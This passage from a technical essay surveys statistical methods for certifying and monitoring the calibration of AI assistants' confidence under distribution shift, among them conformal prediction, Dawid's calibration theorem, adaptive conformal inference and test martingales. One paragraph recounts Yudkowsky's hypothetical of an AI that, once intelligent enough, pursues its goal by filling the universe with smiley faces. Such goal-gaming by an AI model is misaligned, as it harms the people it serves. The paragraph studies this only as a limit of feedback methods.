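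The proof divides questions into a huge number of narrow kinds, arranged in pairs. In a simplified version, the system gets 75% of one kind in each pair wrong and 25% of the other. The two kinds are equally common in the test, so the test error rate is 50%. In deployment, one kind becomes 1.5 times as common and the other half as common. The error rate falls to 37.5% if the kind with fewer errors becomes more common in every pair, and rises to 62.5% if the other kind does.

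The graded answers contain evidence about which kind is riskier, and the new questions about which kind has become more common. But when there are far more pairs than questions, hardly any pair appears in both samples, so the company cannot connect the two facts. A classifier trained to estimate the weights would have the same problem, and can succeed only when the weights follow a simple enough pattern, as they do when there are just two kinds of question.

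Liu and colleagues therefore also study a method that requires the company to list a small number of groups in advance. Within each group, every question must have the same weight, and the method estimates one weight per group. They audited it in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each:

| Method | Settings where it issued certificates | Settings with significantly too many false ones |
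| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Weights estimated for listed groups | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Worst case over all allowed shifts | 0 | 0 |

Weighted conformal prediction failed here because it does not control the error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer. The method with estimated weights made no false claims but rarely made any. In one setting, it needed about a million samples to certify every time, 64 times as many as the method with exact weights, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Its guarantee also assumes that the weights are constant within each group. When Liu and colleagues deliberately let them vary in a way the method could not detect, it issued false certificates.

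Finally, they tested the method on real questions. They calibrated it on SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia articles, for use on NewsQA, which contains questions about news stories. To be approved, the system had to answer at least 60% of the questions with an error rate of at most 10%. The method refused approval in all 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Using the correct answers, the researchers then estimated that Llama could have answered only 5% of the questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek 21%. The refusals were therefore justified, but a method that always refused would have passed this test too. The method that treated its estimates as exact approved Llama in 99.9% of runs, although Llama's actual error rate was about 28%.

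### Deployments as the repeated cases

A developer can avoid assuming a limit on how much the population changes by treating whole deployments as the repeated cases. Suppose 19 hospitals already use the assistant, and the developer has measured the accuracy of its "90% sure" answers at each one. If a twentieth hospital is exchangeable with the others, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that accuracy will be strictly lower there than at all the others. So there is at least a 95% chance that these answers will be at least as accurate there as at the worst of the first 19.

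For example, suppose that between 10% and 60% of questions are hard at each of the 19 hospitals, and that the assistant has its usual accuracy of 95% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. Its overall accuracy then ranges from 80% to 92.5%, so the developer can promise the next hospital at least 80%. A hospital where half the questions are hard would get 82.5%, which meets the guarantee. The developer does not need to know the new hospital's mix, and the argument would still work if accuracy on hard questions differed between hospitals.

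The 95% depends only on the number of hospitals. With k past deployments the figure is k/(k + 1), so 9 deployments give 90% and 99 give 99%, even if the developer grades a million answers in each. Pooling the answers obscures this dependence. If each hospital supplied 1,000 answers and 30% of all the questions were hard, the pooled accuracy would be 87.5%, with an apparent margin of about half a point. That margin applies to the average across these hospitals, whose accuracies differ by up to 12.5 points. Grading more answers makes each hospital's measured accuracy less noisy. With small samples, the guarantee applies to the accuracy the developer would measure at the new hospital in the same way.

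Prediction sets for a new hospital need similar care. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) treats each group as a population drawn at random from a larger collection. An answer from a new group is not exchangeable with the pooled answers, because many pooled answers share a group with one another but none shares a group with the new answer. One remedy is to draw a single answer from each of the 19 hospitals. These answers and the new one are exchangeable, but this method wastes nearly all the data.

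*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses all the answers. It assumes that swapping whole groups, or answers within a group, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each of the 19 hospitals then gets 1/20 of the weight, however many answers it supplied, and the last 1/20 goes to an infinitely high score. With fewer than nine hospitals, the infinite score gets more than 10% of the weight, so a 90% prediction set has to contain every possible answer. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the case where some of the new group's answers have already been graded, as when a developer checks the first week's answers at a new hospital.

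Both methods provide average coverage, so a 90% guarantee permits a complete failure at one hospital in ten. Lee and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee when the data include several independent measurements of each case. It limits the average of the squared error rates, which penalises errors concentrated in a few cases. The average square is 1% if every case has an error rate of 10%, but 10% if one case in ten always fails and the rest never do. The prediction sets can be much wider if the model fits poorly.

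Random-shift models, which the statistician Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues have studied, need fewer deployments because they assume more about each shift. In a simple version, the new population differs from the old one by many small random changes that favour no particular kind of question. The average of any quantity then moves by a random amount with standard deviation δσ, where σ is the standard deviation of that quantity across questions and δ is the same for every quantity. A developer can therefore estimate δ from quantities that need no grading.

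In the running example, the share of hard questions moved by 30 points, and its σ is 40 points, which suggests a δ of about 0.75. For accuracy, σ is 30 points, so a typical change would be about 22 points, while the actual change was 7.5 points. An estimate of δ from one quantity is rough, so a developer would use many. The model avoids the problem of the two worlds by assuming that right answers change about as much as questions do. A new tax law could easily violate this assumption by changing many right answers while people keep asking the same questions.

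Treating deployments as draws also requires them to be comparable. The first hospitals to adopt an assistant may have more expert staff than later ones. Successive months at one hospital are less comparable than separate hospitals, because trends and seasons make their order matter. AI companies also replace their models often, so 19 monthly records could cover several models. A developer with 19 customers could collect all the records in a single month, but if new treatment guidelines then appeared, they would affect every hospital at once and none of the records would reflect them.

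## Guarantees that hold for any sequence of cases

Treating hospitals as the repeated cases still requires the next hospital to resemble the earlier ones, but another family of methods does not require new cases to resemble past ones. In these methods, someone grades each answer soon after the system gives it, and the system uses the grade to adjust its next confidence report or prediction set. The guarantees hold for every sequence of questions and outcomes, including those whose frequencies never converge.

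### Dawid's calibration theorem

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, imagines a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day, using everything known so far. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts follow from a single probability distribution over whatever might happen. Someone then picks out some of the days by any rule that does not use the day's own weather, such as all days with a forecast near 30%, or every day after a wet one. Dawid proved that as the number of chosen days grows,

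(share of chosen days with rain) − (average forecast on those days) → 0,

with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own distribution.

The days need not be alike or independent. Each day scores 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and the error is the score minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero whatever happened before, so the errors behave like winnings in a fair game. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of k errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), or half a percentage point for 10,000 days. Dawid noted that calibration in this sense resembles the frequency definition of probability but does not require repeated trials under constant conditions.

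The theorem describes only what the forecaster believes. A coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is also coherent.

Dawid thought this was a serious problem for Bayesian theory. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the sensible response is to start forecasting 20% on such days. But a coherent forecaster can't make this change, because the original forecasts already took the record into account. Dawid considered the problem harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because people use it tentatively and will modify or discard it if its predictions clearly conflict with reality. Developers can treat an AI assistant's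 confidence the same way, but then any assurance has to come from the grading rather than the assistant's own probabilities.

### A sequence that defeats any fixed rule

Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could be calibrated on every sequence, but left the question open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Suppose that after a forecast of x, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. After a forecast of 30% it rains 80% of the time, and after 90% it rains 10% of the time. The chance of rain never equals the forecast, so no forecaster can be calibrated under this rule.

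Oakes's function has to jump somewhere, as it does at 1/2, because a continuous function from probabilities to probabilities always equals its input at some point. In the earlier example of a bank whose forecasts affect defaults, that point was 20%.

Dawid's 1985 comment on Oakes gives an even simpler version, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points, and errors can't cancel among forecasts of the same value because they are all in the same direction. This defeats any deterministic rule, meaning one whose next forecast is fully determined by the past. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to Putnam in 1963.

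Someone with a copy of an AI assistant could construct such a sequence. They would choose only questions that the assistant gets wrong while reporting at least 50% confidence, or gets right while reporting less. Test makers already do part of this when they keep only the questions that leading models fail.

### Randomised forecasts

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes. Nature wins if the forecaster uses a deterministic rule, but a forecaster who randomises can win by bringing the forecasts and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on every sequence.

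A short proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. It assumes that the number of answers is fixed and that the forecaster uses only whole percentages from 0% to 100%. If the forecaster could see the probability with which Nature will choose each outcome, they could round it, announcing 82% or 83% for a probability of 82.5%, and the forecasts would be calibrated except for rounding and luck. The minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It implies that the forecaster can do equally well without this information by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't show how to compute it.

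The randomness works by making the forecast unpredictable. Against the rule "rain if the forecast is below 50%", the forecaster can toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%. The weather can't depend on the result of the toss, so it no longer always rains when the forecast is 49%.

Each outcome may depend on the forecaster's method and every past forecast, but not on the current random draw. Factual questions satisfy this condition fairly easily, because an answer is right or wrong regardless of which probability the system draws for it. A bank that sets interest rates by its forecasts violates it, because borrowers react to a rate based on the current draw.

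Vovk and Shafer extended the result beyond calibration. In their version, a sceptic bets against the forecasts with a strategy revealed before each forecast. They proved that a randomising forecaster can keep the sceptic from becoming infinitely rich, whatever the outcomes. Many statistical tests can be expressed as betting strategies, so such a forecaster can pass any list of these tests announced in advance.

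### What the rates mean for a million answers

The standard calibration error in this literature is

Σ | m(p) − p × n(p) |,

where the sum runs over every confidence value p the system used, n(p) is the number of answers with that value, and m(p) is how many of them were right. Dividing by the number of answers, T, gives an ECE with a separate bin for each value.

For more than two decades, the best guarantee for T answers was an expected error of order T^(2/3). Zhang (2026) explains this rate in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. Rounding confidence to m evenly spaced values adds an error of order T/m, and controlling the errors at all m values adds one of order √(mT). For a million answers, the two terms balance at m = 100, where each is 10,000, or T^(2/3).

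Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, reduced the exponent below 2/3 by a small, unspecified amount. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order T^0.54389. Dai and Fishelson (October 2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629.

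| Guarantee for a million answers | Total error | Average per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical method, T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1 point |
| Best explicit exponent, T^0.6629 | 9,500 | 0.95 points |
| No method can guarantee less than T^0.54389 | 1,800 | 0.18 points |

These figures leave out constant factors, so only their rough size is meaningful. For comparison, an assistant that knew every true probability and spread its answers evenly over 100 values would have an average gap of about 0.3 points by chance. The remaining theoretical dispute matters little to a developer with a million graded answers, because even one point is small compared with the running example's 7.5 points of overconfidence. But with 1,000 answers, T^(2/3) corresponds to 10 points, which is too large to guarantee much.

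Zhang's forecaster has an exponent below 2/3 and is efficient in the theoretical sense, but it takes on the order of T^(7/2) log T steps, or about 2 × 10²² for a million answers.

Smooth calibration error treats nearby confidence values, such as 74% and 74.1%, as nearly the same. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) established that the best possible error over T answers is of order √T. Its proof ideas came partly from GPT-6 Astra. No forecaster can guarantee an expected error below 9√T/155, which is about 58 for a million answers. The paper also cites a deterministic method whose forecasts always stay within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of perfectly calibrated ones. For a million answers, the whole record could be made perfectly calibrated by changing each report by an average of at most about 0.2 percentage points.

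A deterministic method can succeed here because Dawid's sequence depends on a jump at 50%, and a smooth measure is not sensitive to jumps. But the smooth measure also assigns little error to the earlier assistant that reports 74% when right and 76% when wrong, so the guarantee with the better rate is weaker.

Ji and Gu also point out that when the outcomes are fair coin tosses, the honest forecast is always 50%, but luck still produces a smooth calibration error of order √T. A forecaster can make this error much smaller by shading each forecast slightly to offset past luck. To rule this out, Ji and Gu designed an opponent that penalizes shading by making right answers more likely after the system has had more of them than it forecast, and less likely after it has had fewer.

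### Adaptive prediction sets

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use feedback to adjust prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction picks a cutoff for a target error rate and keeps aiming for that rate. Adaptive conformal inference changes the rate it aims for after every graded case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the long-run target error rate, αₜ is the error rate used to build the set for case t, errₜ is 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005, which makes the next set smaller.

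The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. All the values between the first and the last cancel, leaving

α_T+1 = α₁ + γ × Σ (α − errₜ).

The last value can't be far from the first. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the method returns an empty set, misses, and αₜ falls. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and rearranging the sum gives

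| average of errₜ − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, which is 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000. The argument does not use probability.

The bound of 181 covers both too many misses and too few, but the limit on too many is much lower. Since αₜ starts at 0.1 and never falls below −0.005, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the cases by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the sequence. The larger figure is needed only for too few misses.

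| Graded cases | Bound on the average | Misses the method allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18 points | 0 to 121 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 819 to 1,021 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 points | 9,819 to 10,021 |

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, predicting each day's volatility from past returns. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks, chosen because a version with a fixed target clearly failed on them. The fixed version failed, for example, to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows, varying no more than it would if errors occurred independently at a 10% rate.

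This method is a counterexample to the sceptic's second premise, that a pre-deployment guarantee takes its repetitions from the test population. A developer can promise the figures in the table before release without any test population, because the repetitions are the actual cases in use. Unlike with the methods that assume a limit on the change, the developer doesn't need to know how large the change will be, because the graded answers show when the sets are too small.

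The developer can promise only an average over all cases. The misses could all be answers about rare diseases, and they could also cluster in time. With the settings above, the method could miss 23 times in a row at the start before it returns every possible answer. After a long easy period, when αₜ has risen, it could miss far more times in a row.

### Coverage without information

The trick mentioned earlier, of returning every possible answer 90% of the time and no answer otherwise, also works on any sequence. If the system returns no answer on every tenth case, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, which is closer to the target than adaptive conformal inference guarantees.

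*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) reports overall coverage, the worst coverage over any stretch of 100 or 250 cases, and a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. A method that misses exactly one case in every ten and gives huge intervals for the rest would pass the check on short stretches, but the width of its intervals would give it a very poor score.

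All these methods also need someone to find out the right answers. A stock's volatility is public by the end of the day, but nobody checks most of a chatbot's answers. A developer could grade a random 1% of them and update only on those. The guarantee would then apply to the graded answers, and because they were chosen at random, results for the ungraded answers would be similar, apart from sampling error. At 1%, the developer would need a million answers to get 10,000 graded ones.

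Late grades weaken the guarantee. El Halabi and Brandt show that if the result of each case arrives τ cases later, the method behaves like τ separate copies that take turns, each with its own allowance. With the same settings, the bound grows from 181/T to 181τ/T. After 10,000 cases, a delay of ten cases raises the bound from 1.8 to 18 percentage points. If a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and the grades arrive a day later, the bound after a million answers is above 100%, so it excludes nothing, but the limit on extra misses is 210,000, or 21 points. In practice, the harm depends on how fast conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt note that a delay of ten cases matters more when past errors stay informative for only a few cases than when they stay informative for hundreds.

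### The cost of tight control

Adaptive methods also have a drawback even when the population stays the same. Suppose the cases are independent draws from one population, and an ideal method has exactly a 10% chance of missing each one. Over a million cases it would miss about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of √(0.09 × 1,000,000), or 300. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above can miss at most 21 times more than 100,000 or 181 times fewer. To stay within these limits, it has to correct for ordinary luck, making its sets too large after an unlucky run and too small after a lucky one.

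Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, measured this cost in a paper of November 2026. They require the average error rate to stay within κT^(−β) of the target on every sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. They then suppose that the cases are independent draws after all, and count how often a method disagrees with an ideal one, in the sense that only one of their two sets contains the right answer. The smallest number of disagreements that any method can guarantee is of order

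T^max(1/2, β).

Up to β = 1/2, the long-run guarantee doesn't worsen this rate, because any method has at least order √T disagreements while it learns the right cutoff from data. Above 1/2, the rate worsens. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, so its disagreements grow in proportion to the number of cases and its sets never stabilize. The empty trick also has β = 1. Its chance of covering the next answer is always 100% or 0%, and it disagrees with the ideal method in at least 18% of cases on average.

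Shrinking the steps over time helps but still leaves too many disagreements. With β = 1/2, adaptive conformal inference has on the order of T^(3/4) disagreements, or about 32,000 in a million cases if we ignore constants. The best possible number is on the order of 1,000. Gui and colleagues achieve this with a simple method that uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the count of misses is about to exceed the limit.

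This looks like a good compromise for a developer who thinks the population is probably stable but isn't sure. With β = 1/2 and κ = 1, the average error rate is guaranteed to be within 3.2 points of the target after 1,000 cases, 1 point after 10,000 and 0.1 points after a million. The bound at 1,000 cases is looser than the one for adaptive conformal inference, but the sets are much steadier if no shift occurs.

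### Whether calibration shows knowledge

Foster and Vohra's forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence without knowing any meteorology, so a calibrated record seems to be no evidence of knowledge. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys the research that grew out of this problem. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) proves that a forecaster can pass almost any calibration test, including all the tests in a countable list at once, whatever the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, conclude that such tests have essentially no power to reject a strategic expert.

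They also constructed a test that an ignorant expert can't pass. The earlier *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) had shown that any such test must use predictions contingent on data not yet observed. For example, the expert might have to state today what they would forecast for next Friday after each possible week of weather. Human experts would find this tedious, but an AI developer can come close to providing such predictions by giving the tester a frozen copy of the system to question about any case.

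The objection is strongest for systems that receive grades as they go. Suppose a developer adds a layer to the running example's assistant that sets confidence using only past grades. After the shift to half hard questions, the layer would soon report about 82.5% confidence for every question. Its record would be calibrated, although it could not distinguish easy questions from hard ones. A frozen assistant has no grades to learn from, so if it stays calibrated while the mix of questions changes, its confidence is probably responding to something about the questions.

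The Brier score can distinguish between two calibrated forecasters. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (Steinhardt, 2014) defends a kind of worst-case guarantee that avoids much of the problem. In its example, a gambler sees other people's bets before each horse race. Without assuming anything about the races, the gambler can do almost as well overall as the best of these people, even if there are a billion of them. The gambler's average loss exceeds the best person's by at most about √(ln n / T), where n is the number of people, T is the number of races, and the loss on each race is between 0 and 1. With a billion people, this bound is about 0.14 after 1,000 races and 0.05 after 10,000.

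Steinhardt explains that the guarantee is strong because "we aren't required to do well in an absolute sense". If none of the others know anything about horses, the gambler won't either. Listing every possible strategy doesn't help, because T yes-or-no outcomes allow 2^T sequences of predictions, and with that many strategies the bound stays at 0.83 however long the betting goes on.

Applied to confidence reports, the guarantee can ensure that a developer uses knowledge the system already has. Suppose the developer lists three ways to report the assistant's confidence: always 90%, always 82.5%, or 95% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. The third relies on the system's ability to recognise hard questions, and its long-run Brier score in use is 0.129, against 0.150 for always reporting 90%. After 10,000 graded answers, a method with Steinhardt's guarantee would score within about 0.01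 of the best of the three, even if nobody knew in advance which that would be.

In a comment on Steinhardt's essay, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how such an algorithm would handle a change of context. He imagined an AI that has always produced smiles by making people happy but, once it becomes intelligent enough, fills the universe with tiny smiley faces instead, with no warning in its good record. Steinhardt replied that an agent of roughly human ability would be robust to changes of context, and thought the example too vague to be a good test. He still sketched an answer, in which the AI can always ask its programmers for a small fixed penalty and does so while it is uncertain. He agreed that no method can help without any assumptions, and added that this is true of Bayesian methods too.

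Yudkowsky's example shows a limit of these methods that applies even to ordinary systems. The methods adjust after mistakes, so the mistakes have to be survivable. The bound on the gambler's losses assumes a maximum loss per race, and adaptive conformal inference counts every miss equally. An extra 21 misses may be acceptable in 10,000 answers to trivia questions, but a single miss about a drug dose could be fatal.

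## Certifying calibration and detecting its failure

Adaptive methods correct a system after its mistakes, but a hospital that is about to buy the assistant may want a promise from the start. A certificate is a claim about performance in use, issued with a stated error rate and stated assumptions. It needs six parts:

| Part | Example for the assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | At least 88% of answers marked "90% sure" are right |
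| Population | Questions from this hospital's staff to one version of the assistant |
| Period | January |
| Error rate | The method issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time |
| Assumptions | The developer chose answers to grade at random and graded them correctly |
| Who bears the risk | The developer compensates the hospital if an assumption fails |

The 5% covers only the chance of an unlucky sample, not the chance that an assumption is false, for instance because the graders rely on the same outdated guidelines as the assistant. If the graded answers come from January, extending the certificate to February requires a further assumption about how much can change in a month. Certificates in research papers have the same limit. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies systems that may decline to answer, notes that all its formal guarantees apply only to the distribution used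 for certification.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes two errors a tester can make, rejecting a good system, which hurts the developer, and accepting a bad one, which hurts users. The 5% in the table limits only the second error.

### Measuring, certifying and failing to refute

Suppose the developer grades 1,000 random answers from January and 900 are right. This gives the same 95% interval as the original test, about 88% to 92%. A one-sided lower limit, which allows a 5% chance of overstating the accuracy, the error that would hurt the hospital, is just above 88%. The developer can therefore certify "at least 88% right" but not "at least 90% right".

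Suppose the developer grades only 20 answers and 17 are right. This result does not refute "at least 90% right", because an assistant with 90% accuracy would get 17 or fewer right about a third of the time. But the sample can certify only "at least 65% right". A developer who advertises that a test found no evidence of miscalibration may simply have run a test too small to detect it.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, build this distinction into a procedure for comparing prediction methods. At any moment, each method is certified, ruled out or undecided. A method with no graded cases for some required group stays undecided, however well it performs on the others.

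### A bet against "at least 90% right"

Someone monitoring a deployed system wants to check the record after every graded answer. Repeating an ordinary 5% test each time does not work, because even an assistant that is exactly 90% accurate will eventually fail one by chance. A test martingale avoids this problem. It is the running capital of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

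Here the hypothesis is that each graded answer has at least a 90% chance of being right, whatever happened before. The gambler starts with 1 unit, multiplies the capital by 0.917 after a right answer and multiplies it by 1.75 after a wrong one. These factors are 0.825/0.9 and 0.175/0.1, which compare an accuracy of 82.5% with one of 90%. If the accuracy is exactly 90%, the expected factor is

0.9 × (0.825/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.175/0.1) = 0.825 + 0.175 = 1,

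so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the gambler loses on average.

If the accuracy has fallen to 82.5%, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.825 × ln 0.917 + 0.175 × ln 1.75 ≈ 0.026

per answer. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so it takes about 115 graded answers to reach 20 to 1. Luck matters a good deal. Six wrong answers in a row are enough, but in roughly 6% of runs the gambler would need more than 300 answers.

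Reaching 20 counts as evidence at the 5% level because of Ville's inequality, which takes three steps to derive:

1. If the hypothesis is true, no bet has an expected factor above 1, so the expected capital after any fixed number of answers is at most 1.
2. Capital is never negative. If it were 20 or more with a probability above 5%, those cases alone would push the average above 1. So the probability of having at least 20 after a fixed number of answers is at most 5%. This is Markov's inequality.
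3. Let the gambler stop on reaching 20 and keep the money. The expected capital is still at most 1, so step 2 still applies. But now the gambler ends with at least 20 exactly when the capital reached 20 at any point along the way.

The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. In general, with W_t for the capital after t answers,

P( W_t ≥ 1/α for some t ) ≤ α.

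*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the result by noting that the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most 50%, whether one makes a single fair bet or a whole sequence of them. The developer can therefore look at the record as often as they like.

The threshold is stricter than necessary for a monitor that will run only for a limited time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how a tester can sometimes use a lower threshold by deciding in advance which answer will be the last one monitored. Monitoring beyond that answer may then produce too many false alarms.

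### Choosing the stakes

The gambler's capital tends to grow only if more than about 13.5% of answers are wrong. If accuracy falls to 88%, the hypothesis is false but the capital tends to shrink, and most runs would never trigger an alarm. A more cautious gambler, with factors of 0.978 and 1.2, would detect that fall after about 1,400 graded answers. The developer can also split the initial capital equally between the two strategies, since a mixture of fair bets is fair. Detecting a fall to 82.5% then takes about 140 answers, instead of 115 with the first strategy alone.

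A long good record makes the monitor slow to detect a later drop in accuracy. After 1,000 answers with 900 right, the gambler's capital is down to about 0.0000000002. If accuracy then fell to 82.5%, the gambler would need about 970 more graded answers to reach 20. An e-detector fixes this by adding up bets that start at different times. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that any test martingale can be turned into an e-detector with almost no extra work.

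However, a monitor that keeps starting new bets will eventually raise a false alarm, so its developer can instead guarantee a minimum average wait before one. If a new bet starts at every answer and the alarm sounds when their combined value reaches 10,000, that wait is at least 10,000 graded answers. A fall in accuracy to 82.5% would trigger the alarm after at most about 350 answers on average.

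Some failures are large enough to detect without such care. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. Their prediction sets were meant to cover 90% of cases but covered only 22% to 25% in a different patient dataset. The gambler's original bet, applied to those sets, would reach 20 to 1 after about eight patients. Two of the models gave a single prediction for at least 99% of these patients, so a doctor would have seen almost no sign of uncertainty.

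### Missing grades and changes that cancel out

All these figures count graded answers. If the developer grades a random 1% of answers, the 115 grades needed to detect the fall correspond to 11,500 answers given to users. About 860 more of those answers are wrong than "90% sure" implies. If grades also arrive a week late and the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, it gives another 70,000 answers before the alarm.

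The choice of which answers to grade also matters. Easy questions are often easier to check. If the developer graded only those, the record would show 95% accuracy while the assistant was right 82.5% of the time overall, and the gambler would almost certainly never win. Relying on complaints would instead understate accuracy, because satisfied users seldom report a right answer.

Small changes can escape even a fairly large audit. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor detected a 2.5% pure concept shift only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. Even when a shift is found, correcting for it can leave the system answering far fewer cases. After a 5% shift, recalibrating on fresh labels raised precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of cases the system answered. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered none.

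A bet on overall accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the mix of easy and hard questions stays at 80/20, but an update raises the assistant's accuracy on easy questions from 95% to 100% and lowers it on hard ones from 70% to 50%. Overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, so a bet on the total would not reveal the change. A separate bet against "at least 70% of hard answers are right" could multiply its stake by 0.714 after each right answer and by 1.667 after each wrong one. If the developer monitors ten groups and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, each bet needs to reach 200 instead of 20. The bet on hard questions would reach 200 after about 61 hard answers, or roughly 300 graded answers in all.

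As with multicalibration, adding groups requires little extra data unless the groups are small. Detecting the same fall in accuracy on rare-disease questions, which make up one in 200, would require grading about 12,000 randomly chosen answers. Li and Zhu's procedure also allows separate requirements for groups, provided the system's operator can identify the group before learning the right answer.

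### Certifying a system that just meets its target

A record can refute the claim that the assistant has been at least 90% accurate throughout. It can also certify a lower limit on the average chance of success so far, and Li and Zhu do this without assuming a stable population. But no record can rule out a change tomorrow. If a company replaces the model overnight, yesterday's grades can't show whether the new model is better or worse.

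Certification is difficult even if nothing changes. Li and Zhu prove that a method with at most a 5% chance of ever certifying any system that misses a target also has at most a 5% chance of ever certifying a system that meets it exactly. The result covers independent cases with a constant error rate, which are about the best conditions a tester could hope for.

The proof uses continuity. Whether the method has issued a certificate by the nth answer depends only on the first n grades. The probability of any particular list of grades changes continuously with the system's accuracy, so the probability of a certificate does too. If the probability of a certificate is at most 5% at every accuracy below 90%, it can't jump above 5% at 90%. This is true for every n, so grading more answers does not help.

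A system just above the target can get a certificate, but the number of answers grows with the inverse square of its margin. Li and Zhu's lower bound gives these figures for a method that certifies "at least 90% right" with a 5% error rate and has a 90% chance of approving the system:

| True accuracy | Graded answers needed, at least |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | about 140 |
| 92% | about 1,000 |
| 91% | about 4,100 |
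| 90.1% | about 430,000 |
| 90% | No number is enough |

In Li and Zhu's simulations, a prediction method that exactly met its coverage target received a certificate in one of 1,000 runs, each with 3,000 cases. Liu and colleagues find a similar difficulty under covariate shift for systems close to the limit of what they can achieve.

The result implies that the better calibrated an assistant is, the harder it is to certify that its confidence is not too high. A perfectly calibrated assistant is right on exactly 90% of its "90% sure" answers, so it falls on the boundary. An underconfident assistant that says "90% sure" and is right 95% of the time would pass easily.

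A tolerance solves most of this. If the certificate guarantees 88% accuracy for answers marked "90% sure", a calibrated assistant has a 2-point margin and will eventually pass. The boundary then moves to 88%, but few users would care whether an assistant is 88% or 87.9% accurate. The theorem therefore seems a better reason to put a tolerance in every certificate than to give up on certification.

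### Failure rates in software

Engineers faced the same questions about software in aircraft and trains. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a program's reliability always depends on its environment. For example, the same operating system can fail far more often at one site than at another. Engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because they did not know how to describe the "stress" that an environment places on software.

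The randomness in such a failure rate comes from the inputs. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out, and either meets its specification or does not. It fails at unpredictable times because its environment gives it unpredictable inputs. Similarly, the assistant's 82.5% accuracy came from running the same assistant on a new mix of questions.

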